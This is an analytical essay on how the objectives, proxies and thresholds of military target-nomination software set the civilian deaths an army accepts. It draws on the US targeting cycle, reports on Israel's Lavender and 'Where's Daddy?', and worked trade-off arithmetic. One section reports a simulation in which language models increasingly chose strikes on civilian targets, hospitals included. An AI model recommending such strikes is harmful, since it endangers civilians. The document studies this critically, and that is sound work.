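# How the objectives of target-nomination systems set the civilian harm a military tolerates

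## How a target reaches a commander, and what the law says about civilian harm

Target nomination is the stage of military planning at which someone proposes a person, place or object for attack, before anyone approves a strike. Military staffs long did this by hand, but software now does a growing share of the work. It searches phone records, drone footage and intelligence reports for possible targets and passes them to the officers who decide. Engineers build the software, or commanders use it, to maximise some quantity, such as certainty about where a person is or the number of targets per day. The choice of quantity affects how many civilians die, even when nobody has made a decision about civilians.

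Suppose an army has identified a man as a fighter and wants to kill him. At night he sleeps in a flat, with his wife and children in the next room and neighbours above and below. By day he drives alone on a road outside town. An analyst can be almost certain where he is at night, because his phone lies still beside the bed from eleven until six. His location is less certain on the road, because the phone is moving, its position arrives a few minutes late, and he may have lent the car to his brother. If the rule is to propose each target at the time and place where his location is most certain, the staff or a program will propose striking the flat. They will do the same for nearly anyone who has a home. The rule has no term for anyone except the target, so nobody compares the danger to his family and neighbours with the danger to others on an empty road. Simple arithmetic can show how many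 more civilian deaths the extra certainty entails, but whoever wrote the rule never had to consider that number.

A real Israeli program called "Where's Daddy?" may come close to this case. According to press reports cited in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), it uses mobile phone data to alert its operators when a person already marked as a target is at a given location.

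Attacking a workplace at night can cause less harm than attacking it by day, because people go home in the evening. In a presentation on targeting, Van Hoofstat (2018) gives the example of a headquarters in a scenario set around Tripoli. The target is marked "D:250, N:12", apparently the casualties to expect by day and by night, with the instruction "Night time attack only". By restricting the attack to the hours when fewer people are in the building, the planners cut the expected casualties about twentyfold.

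### The six phases of the US targeting cycle

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a released US manual, describes how a proposal goes from an analyst to a commander and then to a pilot. NATO uses much the same process. The 2018 edition is no longer current. In *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, Amoussou (2026) cites internal documents seen by Bloomberg and reports that the Pentagon approved a revision in April 2026 that allows more use of artificial intelligence in designating targets. The 2018 text divides the work into six phases, which can overlap and repeat.

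In the first phase, the commander sets objectives and issues guidance on what matters most, how staff must identify a target, and what they may do to it.

The second phase is target development, and nomination happens here. An analyst who spots a potential target opens an electronic folder on it. When the folder holds enough intelligence to meet the command's standards, the entry joins a list of candidates. Intelligence agencies may then vet it, but only if the commander asks, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against vetting everything because the agencies lack the capacity. Next comes validation, in which a board checks the candidate against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. From the validated lists, the air, land and sea components nominate the targets they want struck in a given period, and staff merge these requests into one ranked list. If the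 list is longer than the available forces can handle, they draw a cut line across it. (The manual attaches the word "nomination" both to the analyst's first entry and to the component's later request. Software can produce either.)

Staff first formally consider civilian harm in the third phase, capabilities analysis, when they match a weapon to the target and estimate its effects. Collateral damage estimation, or CDE, is the procedure for predicting harm to civilians and civilian objects before a strike. By this point the proposal usually specifies a place, so for the man at home, staff would count the people around the flat. They can lower the estimate by choosing a smaller bomb, and they can suggest striking at another hour. But the sequence does not by itself make them compare a strike at the flat with one on the road.

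In the fourth phase, the commander approves, rejects or changes the draft list, with the collateral damage estimates available. If the expected harm exceeds the criteria for that theatre of war, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Joint Chiefs say that nobody should make such a decision "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process".

Units plan and carry out the strike in the fifth phase. For targets that appear suddenly or may soon vanish, this phase contains a faster loop: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. Estimation and approval happen in the "target" step. The Joint Chiefs accept that staff may know less about such a target than about one they planned for. An alert that a wanted man has just come home would naturally feed into this loop. In the sixth phase, combat assessment, staff judge what the strike achieved, what collateral damage it caused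 and whether to attack again.

The US military used targeting software well before the current wave of AI. By 2018, the Joint Targeting Toolbox, a software package described by the Joint Chiefs, already supported target development, weapon selection and target nomination, though no single tool automated the whole cycle. The main US system today is Palantir's Maven Smart System. Every US combatant command uses it, according to *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026). It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, cited in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026). *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that a US Army corps using Maven did with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in 2003.

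The second and third phases seem to have changed most. In the air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, US forces reportedly used Maven with Anthropic's language model Claude to identify priority targets and help select munitions, according to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026). Tucker's *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) describes a further step under way, a tool built from software agents. Blanchard and Bruun thought in 2025 that AI support for the first phase, setting overall aims, was still more an aspiration than a fact.

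### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Most of these programs are decision-support systems, which analyse data to inform a decision that a human formally makes. Some only describe the data, by filtering it and flagging what is in it. Others predict, for example, where enemy troops will move, or recommend actions, as target-nomination programs do. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects a target and applies force to it without further human action once someone has switched it on. It need not contain AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons.

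If an autonomous weapon mistakes a civilian for a fighter, it attacks the civilian unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support system's mistake does no harm until a person believes it and acts. Blanchard and Bruun also point out that the same hardware can be either kind of system. The Patriot air-defence missile, for example, has a manual mode, in which the operator decides to fire, and an automatic mode, in which the system engages on its own. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, describes a Pentagon where no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

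Admiral Brad Cooper, the US commander for the Middle East, wrote in March 2026 that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". That may well be true of every system discussed so far, but it does not solve the problem of the man in the flat. An officer who approves or rejects the flat as a target makes a final decision, but only after the program's ranking has influenced which targets the officer sees, and where and when they would be struck.

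### Objective, proxy, threshold and setting

A parcel company offers a harmless parallel. Its managers want customers to be in when the van calls, so its engineers write scheduling software that maximises the share of parcels handed over at the first attempt. That share is the *objective*, the quantity that people build or use a system to maximise. The software cannot observe whether a customer is in, so it uses the position of the customer's phone as a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the company wants to know. It sends a van only if the estimated chance of finding someone in is above 85 per cent, a cut-off known as a *threshold*. The threshold is one of the *settings*, the adjustable parts of the system or its use that change the output. Others are the hours at which vans may call and the age at which a phone position counts as out of date.

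After a month of this, the vans all arrive at supper time. Nobody at the company wanted to interrupt supper, but people's phones are at home then and the objective doesn't count interruptions. Without any new code, a manager could end the nuisance by changing the permitted hours, or make it worse by paying drivers for each completed delivery, since a work target can serve as an objective just as well as a formula can.

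Location certainty is the estimated probability that the target is at the place to be struck at the time of the strike. It is the equivalent in target nomination of "the customer is in." Here too, a phone's location is often used as a proxy for its owner's, although the phone can be at home when its owner is not.

### The rule of proportionality

The central treaty rule on how much civilian harm an attack may cause is Article 51(5)(b) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. It forbids as indiscriminate any attack that the attacker can expect to cause incidental civilian deaths or injuries, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these, that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Lawyers call this the rule of proportionality. The United States has signed but not ratified the Protocol, and Israel has done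 neither, but the US Joint Chiefs of Staff state the same test in almost the same words in the legal appendix to their manual.

Lawyers judge a commander by the civilian harm and military advantage that a reasonable commander would have expected from the information available before the attack, so the death toll alone does not show whether the commander broke the rule. The Protocol sets no numerical threshold for "excessive" harm and no ratio of civilian deaths to military gain. The test also applies to each attack separately. If the man in the flat matters enough to the enemy's war effort, a strike on the flat might pass the test even though a strike on the road would have killed nobody else.

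The attacker also has a separate duty to take feasible precautions to verify the target and to avoid or minimise civilian harm, including harm that would not be excessive. Even if the strike on the flat satisfies proportionality because the expected civilian harm is not excessive, a lawyer applying precautions would still ask whether the army could have waited until the target was on the road.

### What kinds of evidence exist

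An auditor with the right clearance can demand the code, settings and logs. Outsiders have to rely on weaker evidence, and how much they can prove with it varies widely.

Released manuals are strong evidence of the procedures a military sets for its staff, but poor evidence of what staff do in practice. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, publicised one of them, a 230-page US instruction on target development. Manuals also go out of date, as the 2018 targeting manual has. Court judgments are more reliable evidence of what the law requires of an attacker, though judges usually see only the facts the parties present.

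Leaks can be more current, but the public usually sees only what a reporter selects from them. The revised US doctrine is one example. Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, a post on a software company's blog, quotes it as providing for "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If the quotation is accurate, it would describe something beyond decision support, but a secondhand fragment is weak evidence without the surrounding text.

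Anonymous testimony is often the only evidence of how a targeting unit works in practice. Human Rights Watch draws on reporting by the Israeli-Palestinian outlet *+972 Magazine*, whose sources were intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that nominated tens of thousands of people suspected of links to Palestinian armed groups. Such accounts can reveal practices that no military would put in a manual, but readers cannot check what a witness was in a position to see.

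Official statements and denials give the military's side. In June 2024, two months after the Lavender story, the Israeli military published its own account of how it uses data technologies in intelligence work. Such statements commit a military to specific claims that an auditor can test. However, the military is also the party with the most to lose, and a statement about who makes the decision, like Admiral Cooper's, can be accurate and still omit what the software maximises.

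Groups outside the military also record casualties. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for one such group, Airwars, examined early US use of AI targeting in Somalia and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the technology had reduced it. A before-and-after comparison like this gives direct evidence about outcomes, but it is harder to separate the software's effect from that of other changes at the time, such as changes in commanders or their rules.

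No military appears to have published the objective of a nomination system. The closest description in the US manual is of the software that pairs weapons with targets in the third phase. The Joint Chiefs write in an appendix that it looks for pairings that "minimize forces required to meet the commander's objectives". Elsewhere they write that the purpose of the same phase is to get the intended result with sufficient force "while minimizing collateral damage and waste of resources". Only the second statement covers harm to civilians. The separate collateral damage estimate may compensate for the omission, and one sentence in an appendix is hardly a specification, but an auditor would still want to know which statement the engineers had worked from.

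## Working out the trade-off an objective implies

This example returns to the man with the flat and the car, using invented figures. A strike on the flat at night has a 0.9 probability of killing him and kills 6 civilians on average. A strike on his car has a 0.5 probability of killing him and kills 1 civilian on average. A program that maximises the probability of success proposes the flat, because 0.9 is more than 0.5, and would still propose it if that strike killed 60 civilians.

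To find out what this choice implies, give each expected civilian death a weight, *w*, and subtract it from the score. The flat now scores 0.9 − 6*w* and the road 0.5 − *w*. The flat still wins only if

0.9 − 6*w* > 0.5 − *w*

which simplifies to *w* < 0.08. At a weight of exactly 0.08, it takes 12.5 civilian deaths to cancel out one success. So whoever picks the flat, knowingly or not, accepts at least 12.5 civilian deaths for one more expected success. This is the implied trade-off rate. A quicker way to get it is to divide the extra deaths by the extra probability of success:

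(6 − 1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.5) = 12.5

With a hundred such men, striking them all at home kills 90 of them and 600 civilians, while striking them all on the road kills 50 of them and 100 civilians. Striking at home therefore kills 40 more fighters and 500 more civilians.

The rate of civilian deaths per fighter to use for the flats depends on the alternative. If the only alternative is not to strike at all, the right rate is the lower one, fewer than 7, since 600 civilians die for 90 fighters. But if the army could strike the road instead, it could kill 50 fighters with 100 civilian deaths. Choosing the flats then adds 500 civilian deaths for 40 more fighters, or 12.5 each. An auditor therefore needs to know what else the program could have proposed.

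The 12.5 is a minimum, because a single choice shows only that the rate accepted was no lower. The program gives no weight to civilian deaths, so it would have accepted any rate. A refusal gives a maximum. Suppose an officer turns down a strike on another man's house that would have added 0.2 to the probability of success and 8 to the expected deaths, a rate of 40 (8 divided by 0.2). If the same officer approved the strike on the flat, is consistent, and thinks the two men equally important, the officer's own rate lies between 12.5 and 40.

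Targets often differ in importance. An army might accept a rate of 12.5 for a man about to order rocket fire on a town and refuse it for his driver, but a program that ranks by location certainty proposes the flat in both cases. The rate also depends on the accuracy of the estimates behind it. If analysts think 3 civilians will die in the flat when the true figure is 6, the calculated rate drops from 12.5 to 5, but just as many people die. A rate alone cannot establish whether a strike is legal, because the Protocol contains no ratio to compare it with.

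### A cap in place of a weight

A military can cap civilian deaths instead of weighting them. With a cap of 20 expected deaths per strike, both options are allowed and the program still picks the flat. With a cap of 5, it has to drop the flat and proposes the road. A cap of 6 or more doesn't change this choice.

Below the cap, expected deaths don't affect how the program ranks its options. Suppose the cap is 5 and a new option turns up, a café where the man sometimes stops, with a 0.51 probability of success and 4 expected deaths. The program ranks the café above the road, adding 3 expected deaths for a 0.01 gain in probability, a rate of 300 expected deaths per additional expected success. Keeping the cap and subtracting 0.01 for each expected death would reverse the ranking, because the road would score 0.49 and the café 0.47.

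The penalty for one more death goes from zero to infinite at the cap, so a small change in an estimate can decide whether a strike is allowed. If an analyst revises the figure for the flat from 6 to 5, the strike goes from forbidden to preferred. In practice, casualty cut-off values usually send a strike to a more senior officer instead of forbidding it. This makes the change at the cut-off less abrupt, but harm below it still carries no penalty.

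A weight on civilian deaths does not rule out very large harms. At 0.01 per death, a strike with a 0.9 probability of success and 80 expected civilian deaths scores 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1, which is still better than doing nothing. A designer who wants to discourage small harms and rule out very large ones needs both a weight and a cap.

### The value of waiting

If the man drives the same road every day, the army can try again the next day. Suppose it makes up to three attempts and stops when one succeeds. If the attempts are independent, all three fail with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so the plan succeeds with probability 0.875. The army always makes a first attempt, makes a second half the time, and makes a third a quarter of the time. This gives an average of 1.75 attempts and 1.75 civilian deaths.

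The three-day plan is nearly as likely to succeed as the strike on the flat, with less than a third of the deaths. Choosing the flat implies a rate of 4.25 ÷ 0.025, or 170 civilian deaths per extra success. With a fourth attempt, striking on the road is better on both counts, with a 0.9375 chance of success and 1.875 expected deaths. But an objective that scores only the next strike compares 0.9 with 0.5 and leaves out the three-day plan, so engineers can exclude waiting without anyone deciding that it is unacceptable.

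The calculation assumes that the man comes back, that a failed attempt does not alert him, and that delay does little harm. The second assumption is the weakest, because a man will probably change his habits after his car is hit while his brother is driving it. The table shows how the result changes when an assumption fails.

| Alternative to the flat (invented figures) | Probability of success | Expected civilian deaths | Rate implied by picking the flat |
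|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt on the road | 0.5 | 1 | 12.5 |
| Up to three attempts, and he always returns | 0.875 | 1.75 | 170 |
| Up to three, with an even chance after each failure that he stays away for good | 0.66 | 1.31 | 19 |
| Up to three, with each delay cutting the value of killing him by a fifth | 0.78 (after the cuts) | 1.75 | 35 |
| Up to three, but whatever spoils the first attempt spoils them all | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |

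The last row covers cases such as when the man has given his phone away. The army then keeps striking the wrong car, so persistence is worse than a single attempt. If the man is going to order an attack tonight, a three-day plan is no use, and the right comparison is between single strikes.

The army can also hold fire until a drone crew confirms that he is at the wheel. Suppose the crew can confirm this on half of all days, and that a confirmed strike always succeeds and kills 1 civilian on average. The probability of success over three days is again 0.875, but nobody is killed or alerted on days without confirmation, so expected civilian deaths fall to 0.875. Choosing the flat over this plan implies a rate of 205.

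### Omitted terms, proxies, constraints and time horizons

A value choice about civilians can enter an objective by four routes, and the example contains all of them.

The simplest case is an objective that leaves civilians out, which is mathematically the same as giving them a weight of zero. *Optimal allocation in combat models with multiple battlefields* (2026), for example, models a commander who divides units among several battlefields to maximise total enemy losses. The alternative objectives include the number of battlefields cleared of the enemy and the number of the commander's own units that survive. None of these objectives has a term for civilians. The omission does no harm in a theoretical study of two armies, and anyone can see it in the formula, but it would matter if somebody reused the objective for fighting in a city.

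A proxy can shift the trade-off even when the formula looks right. Suppose the man's phone is by the bed every night, but he is away one night in three. The program still scores the flat at 0.9, while the true probability of success is 0.6. His family is at home whether or not he is there. The rate is now 5 ÷ 0.1, or 50. If he were away every other night, the flat would be worse than the road on both counts, and the program would still propose it.

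Constraints can also increase civilian harm. In the example, a rule that the program may propose only strikes with a probability of success of at least 0.6 rules out the strike on the road and leaves the one on the flat, even though the rule may seem to protect against hitting the wrong person.

The time horizon is how far ahead the program counts results. As the three-day plan shows, a short horizon leaves out results that come later. A quota can also shorten the horizon, because a team that has to deliver a fixed number of targets by evening has little use for a plan that may take days.

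### The health-care algorithm that predicted cost

The proxy route has a well-documented civilian precedent. Health systems in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Places are scarce, so the health systems use commercial software to find candidates. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million people a year. The developers assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would benefit most. But illness has no single precise measure, so they trained the software to predict what each patient would cost. This was reasonable because sick people do cost more, insurers keep good records of spending, and the programmes existed partly to save money.

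*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product using the records of 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The software did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But at the score above which the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients 3.8. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers to care and to how the health system treats Black patients as explanations. The software correctly predicted that Black patients would cost less, and so it ranked them as if they needed less care. In a simulation that removed the gap in health between Black and white patients with the same score,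 the Black share of those automatically selected rose from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

The team then trained three new versions on the same data by the same method, changing only the quantity to predict. Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-risk group when the software predicted total cost, 21.0 per cent when it predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. All three versions predicted each other's outcomes reasonably well, so a developer who compared them only on accuracy would have had little warning that the choice could nearly double the share of Black patients in that group.

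The hospital referred patients above the 55th percentile of risk to their own doctors, who saw information from the patients' records and considered whether to enrol them. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2 per cent were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance. Picking the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9 per cent. This is a reason to doubt that an officer's final approval will correct for what a nomination score leaves out.

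The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. It then worked with the researchers on a new measure that combined predicted health with predicted cost. Before the change, Black patients in the national data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The new measure cut this excess by 84 per cent, to 7,758. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a later study that used a different statistic, also found a racial gap among high-risk patients when the software predicted cost, but no significant gap when it predicted chronic conditions. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* used the same case to examine which facts about a patient the software should use as inputs.

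Obermeyer and colleagues could find the problem because the hospital had diagnoses and blood tests that did not depend on cost. A similar check on a nomination system would require an independent record of who was in the building, which is much harder to get, especially after the strike.

### Published models that write the trade-off out

Researchers have published several models that include civilian harm in the formula. None is known to be in military use, though Kwik, Zurek and van Engers write in *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* that any comparable military system would probably stay confidential. But the models show what a designer has to decide once the trade-off is explicit.

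*Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023) describes a hypothetical targeting system built around the targeting cycle, and it is the most detailed on the legal side. A commander could delegate the whole job to the system or just one module, such as the proportionality test. The software lists the available options, each a combination of target, weapon and method of delivery. It predicts each option's possible results and their probabilities, scores every result for military advantage and for civilian welfare, and averages the scores, weighted by probability.

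Five tests then remove options. Three of them discard options that use forbidden weapons, fall short of the commander's minimum requirements, or harm civilians more than another option with the same military advantage. The other two use the ratio of civilian harm to military advantage. In their plainest form, given by Kwik and colleagues, these two tests make an option legal if its ratio does not exceed a fixed limit and require the system to select the option with the lowest ratio. The 2023 version then ranks any remaining options by military advantage. Read literally, this ranking matters only when options tie for the lowest ratio.

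If the probability of success stands in for military advantage, the ratio on the invented numbers is 6 ÷ 0.9, or about 6.7, for the flat and 1 ÷ 0.5, or 2, for the road. The system picks the road if the legal limit is at least 2. But an option with no expected civilian deaths has a ratio of zero, so it beats every other option even if it has almost no chance of success. The commander's minimum requirements are meant to exclude such options.

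Adding a minimum of 0.6 makes the order of the tests important. Zurek and colleagues apply every test to the full list of options. The road fails the minimum, the flat fails the test for the lowest ratio, and the system proposes no attack. If an engineer instead applied the minimum first and then looked for the lowest ratio among the remaining options, the system would propose attacking the flat, provided the legal limit allowed it. Two teams could therefore implement the same five tests and build systems that differ on whether to propose bombing a family.

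Zurek and colleagues do not give a number for the legal limit. The scores for harm and advantage come either from formulas the designers write or from a program trained on examples that people scored by hand. In the second case, the people who scored the examples set the trade-off rate, perhaps without thinking of it in those terms. Zurek and colleagues call this scoring "the key technical and moral challenge". They write that all commanders would agree that 5 civilian deaths are better than 10, but that it is less clear how to compare a farmer's death with a health worker's.

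Akay, Tolley and Abbass (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command*, try to derive the weights statistically. A commander may want to simulate far more scenarios than people could judge one by one, so people would approve the ethical measures beforehand and choose among a few finalists afterwards. In between, software would calculate how much each measure should count, giving more weight to measures whose variation across simulated situations helps to distinguish the options. If casualties stay high in every scenario, they therefore "contribute less to the decision and should be given less weight". Akay and colleagues defend this by saying that the decision-maker has already built the importance of each measure into its scale. The method therefore relies heavily on those scales being set well.

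Their worked example, with synthetic data, asks in which of two scenarios an autonomous weapon would be better to use. The first scores 15 for force protection, which stands for military advantage, and 4 for proportionality. The second scores 8 and 10. The first scenario wins whenever force protection gets more than about 46 per cent of the total weight. Akay and colleagues calculate the weights in three ways:

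| Method | Weight on force protection | Weight on proportionality | Score, first scenario | Score, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of the variation between scenarios | 0.54 | 0.46 | 9.94 | 8.92 |
| Difference from the other measures | 0.50 | 0.50 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| Gap between the simulation and an expert's expectations | 0.07 | 0.93 | 4.77 | 9.86 |

The reversal in the last row, which Akay and colleagues take as evidence that human judgement should go into the weights, comes from the gap between the expert's figures and the simulation's. The method gives a measure more weight the larger this gap is, and the gap happened to be larger for proportionality. The expert never said that proportionality deserved 93 per cent, and if the expert's figures had matched the simulation exactly, it would have got a weight of zero. In the first method, the formula contradicts its description.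 A measure that varies by similar amounts in all the options is supposed to count for little, but the formula gives it the most weight. An auditor would therefore have to check the arithmetic as well as the description.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulate a proportionality assessment that a human planner and an AI adviser carry out together. The imagined operation is a cyberattack that would switch off the air defences of a coastal city for an hour, with a risk of cutting hospital data links. The model follows six quantities over time: the human's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared picture of the situation, the human's trust in the AI, the authority delegated to the AI, and the human's mental workload. Equations link them. The AI's authority, for instance, changes at a rate of

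0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty

Maathuis and Cools set these coefficients themselves, as the oversight policy of their scenario. With their starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the rate is 0.18, so the AI's authority initially rises.

For about half an hour, the expected military advantage slightly outweighs the expected harm. Then trust collapses under the high uncertainty, the AI loses its authority, and the balance turns negative. The balance is positive for only 44 per cent of the planning window, so the team has to delay, abort or plan again. In this run, the safeguard works. But in the model the military advantage depends partly on how much authority the AI has, so the same attack looks more proportionate when the human delegates more. Building in that dependence is also a value choice, and it is easy to miss among six interacting equations.

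### Language models without a written objective

A researcher can measure how much civilian harm a language model tolerates when it recommends courses of action, even though the model has no formula for that harm that an auditor could read. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises with three models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each run, a single model played six nations over 14 turns, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from diplomacy to air strikes. Drinkall gave each strike on a civilian or dual-use target a casualty value averaged from three historical cases, ranging from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

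The average value of the strikes chosen rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Llama averaged 28.4 over whole runs and Gemini 17.6, though that difference could be due to chance. Llama also averaged 3.47 strikes per run on purely civilian targets, such as hospitals, compared with 0.90 for Gemini, and this difference is less likely to be due to chance.

The casualty values are rough, newer models have replaced all three models tested, and nations choosing strikes from a menu differ greatly from an analyst nominating one man. No one can calculate an implied trade-off rate from the results, because Drinkall measured the strikes' harm but not what they achieved. But the same instructions led to different amounts of harm depending on which company's model received them. Drinkall concludes that choosing a model for deployment is a choice about acceptable legal and moral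 risk, though a procurement office could make it based on price.

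## Finding the settings that decide who is struck, when and where

Officers who worked with Israel's targeting programs in Gaza have told reporters about settings that militaries do not publish. An auditor can use their accounts to estimate roughly how each setting changed the number of civilian deaths. Nearly all the officers spoke anonymously, and the Israeli military disputes much of what they said.

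The most detailed account is *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had used AI to find targets in the war that followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. They described three programs. Lavender rates people by how likely they are to be militants. The Gospel, called Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings. "Where's Daddy?" tracks phones and alerts an officer when a marked man comes home.

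The best check on Abraham is *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation. Its reporters reviewed dozens of military records and interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including over 25 who had helped to vet, approve or strike targets.

### Database or scoring system

According to Abraham's sources, Lavender rates almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to the military wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller allied group. The military denies this. In an April 2024 statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database*, it called Lavender "not a system, but simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using any AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist.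 In a longer account, *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing* (IDF, 2024; updated October 2026), it adds that analysts may not treat someone as a target only because Lavender lists him.

If the military is right, Lavender has no score or threshold for an auditor to inspect. But in a February 2023 lecture, the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a program "for finding new terrorists" that has both. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, according to footage that Abraham obtained. He also stressed that people make the final decision. Human Rights Watch (2024), in a question-and-answer document, concludes that the program was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The denial could still be accurate if the scores come from another program, but then an auditor would need to see that program.

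Kingsley's reporting partly supports the military. Sixteen soldiers and officials described databases, including Lavender, that list the phone numbers and home addresses of suspected militants. But a database can also hold scores, and a man's safety depends on how officers use his entry. Three officers told the New York Times that in some units a man counted as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him. Officers elsewhere confirmed a man only if they overheard him talking about his role in Hamas's military wing. The military replied that relying on Lavender alone was never its policy and that superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so.

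Elliott (2024) argues in *Expedient or Reckless?*, a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, that the military is describing what it designed the tools to do, while the anonymous officers are describing how people used them after 7 October. Cox, a former US military lawyer, replied to the post that anonymous sources may be biased or poorly informed, and that it was equally reasonable to conclude that the Israeli military cares about the law and used technology to improve its targeting. His objection to the sourcing is weaker now that a second newspaper, with many more interviews, has reported accounts of the same practice, although some officers may have spoken to both.

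Sylvia, an analyst at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, has become less sceptical of the reports. RUSI's *Israel’s Targeting AI*, a commentary on The Gospel, rated the odds of Israel using such a sophisticated and autonomous system as "low". In a later RUSI commentary, *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, Sylvia wrote that the Lavender reports had challenged many assumptions, but that nobody could settle the facts without access to the systems. Sylvia points out that even a tool that only finds correlations in intelligence would be a decision-support system, and that analysts would need to know how reliable the correlations were.

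The military's descriptions of The Gospel have also shifted in emphasis. In November 2023 its spokesperson said that the system used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’*. By June 2024, the military was saying that the system only suggests objects for an analyst to research and cannot generate targets on its own. In a statement to the Associated Press, published in Fortune (2025), it said that its AI tools "make more targets faster, but not at the expense of accuracy". These statements are compatible if an analyst properly checks every suggestion, but they leave little doubt that the military valued the tools for their speed.

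Later work has added criticism but little new detail about the settings. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) examined individual strikes and questioned Lavender's accuracy and the amount of human checking. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis that Lavender breaches international humanitarian law. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. In October 2026 Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu ordered the investigation and prosecution of soldiers who appear in *NAZA*, a film by Abraham and Rachel Szor about the AI systems, but his order does not confirm what they said (Akram-Boshar, *Netanyahu Orders Investigation and Prosecution of Israeli Soldiers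 in NAZA*, 2026). Nobody appears to have published Lavender's thresholds, training data or logs, so the 2024 accounts remain the main evidence on its settings.

### The label "Hamas operative"

Engineers train a program like Lavender on labelled examples, and here the label was "Hamas operative". A source who had worked with the data science team told Abraham that the team used the term loosely. The source said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers, whom the source did not consider militants. Only this source has described the contents of the training data. The military does not discuss them in its published replies, since it denies that Lavender predicts anything.

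The effect of a loose label depends on the training method. Human Rights Watch infers from the Unit 8200 lecture that the engineers used *positive-unlabelled learning*. Engineers using this method start with a list of known members and a much larger population they know little about. The program finds traits that are common on the list and searches for them in everyone else. It gets no list of confirmed civilians, so the list of members is its only definition of a member.

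Adding civil defence workers to that list therefore endangers both those workers and people who phone, message and move around as they do, because the program raises those people's ratings too. The same source told Abraham that the decision made civilians more likely to become targets by mistake. Other sources said that Lavender had wrongly flagged police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

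Who is struck depends on the traits used to rate people as well as on the label. A 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander on how to build a "target machine" lists traits that could raise a person's rating, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, and moving house often. Civilians displaced by war also change phones and addresses. If Lavender used these traits, its ratings for ordinary families would have risen as the bombing continued.

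An officer whom Abraham calls B. also said Israel had not routinely tracked junior militants before the war, so the known members on the list were probably more senior on average than the men the army now wanted to find. The program would therefore have been searching for foot soldiers by their resemblance to commanders.

The military also widened its own definition of a target, and the evidence for this is much stronger. Abraham's sources said that in earlier wars the army treated only senior militants as "human targets" whom it could kill at home. Kingsley reports that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers strike even the lowest-ranking fighters. The military's definition also included lookouts and money changers suspected of handling Hamas funds. The military has acknowledged that its rules of engagement changed after the attack but says they remained lawful.

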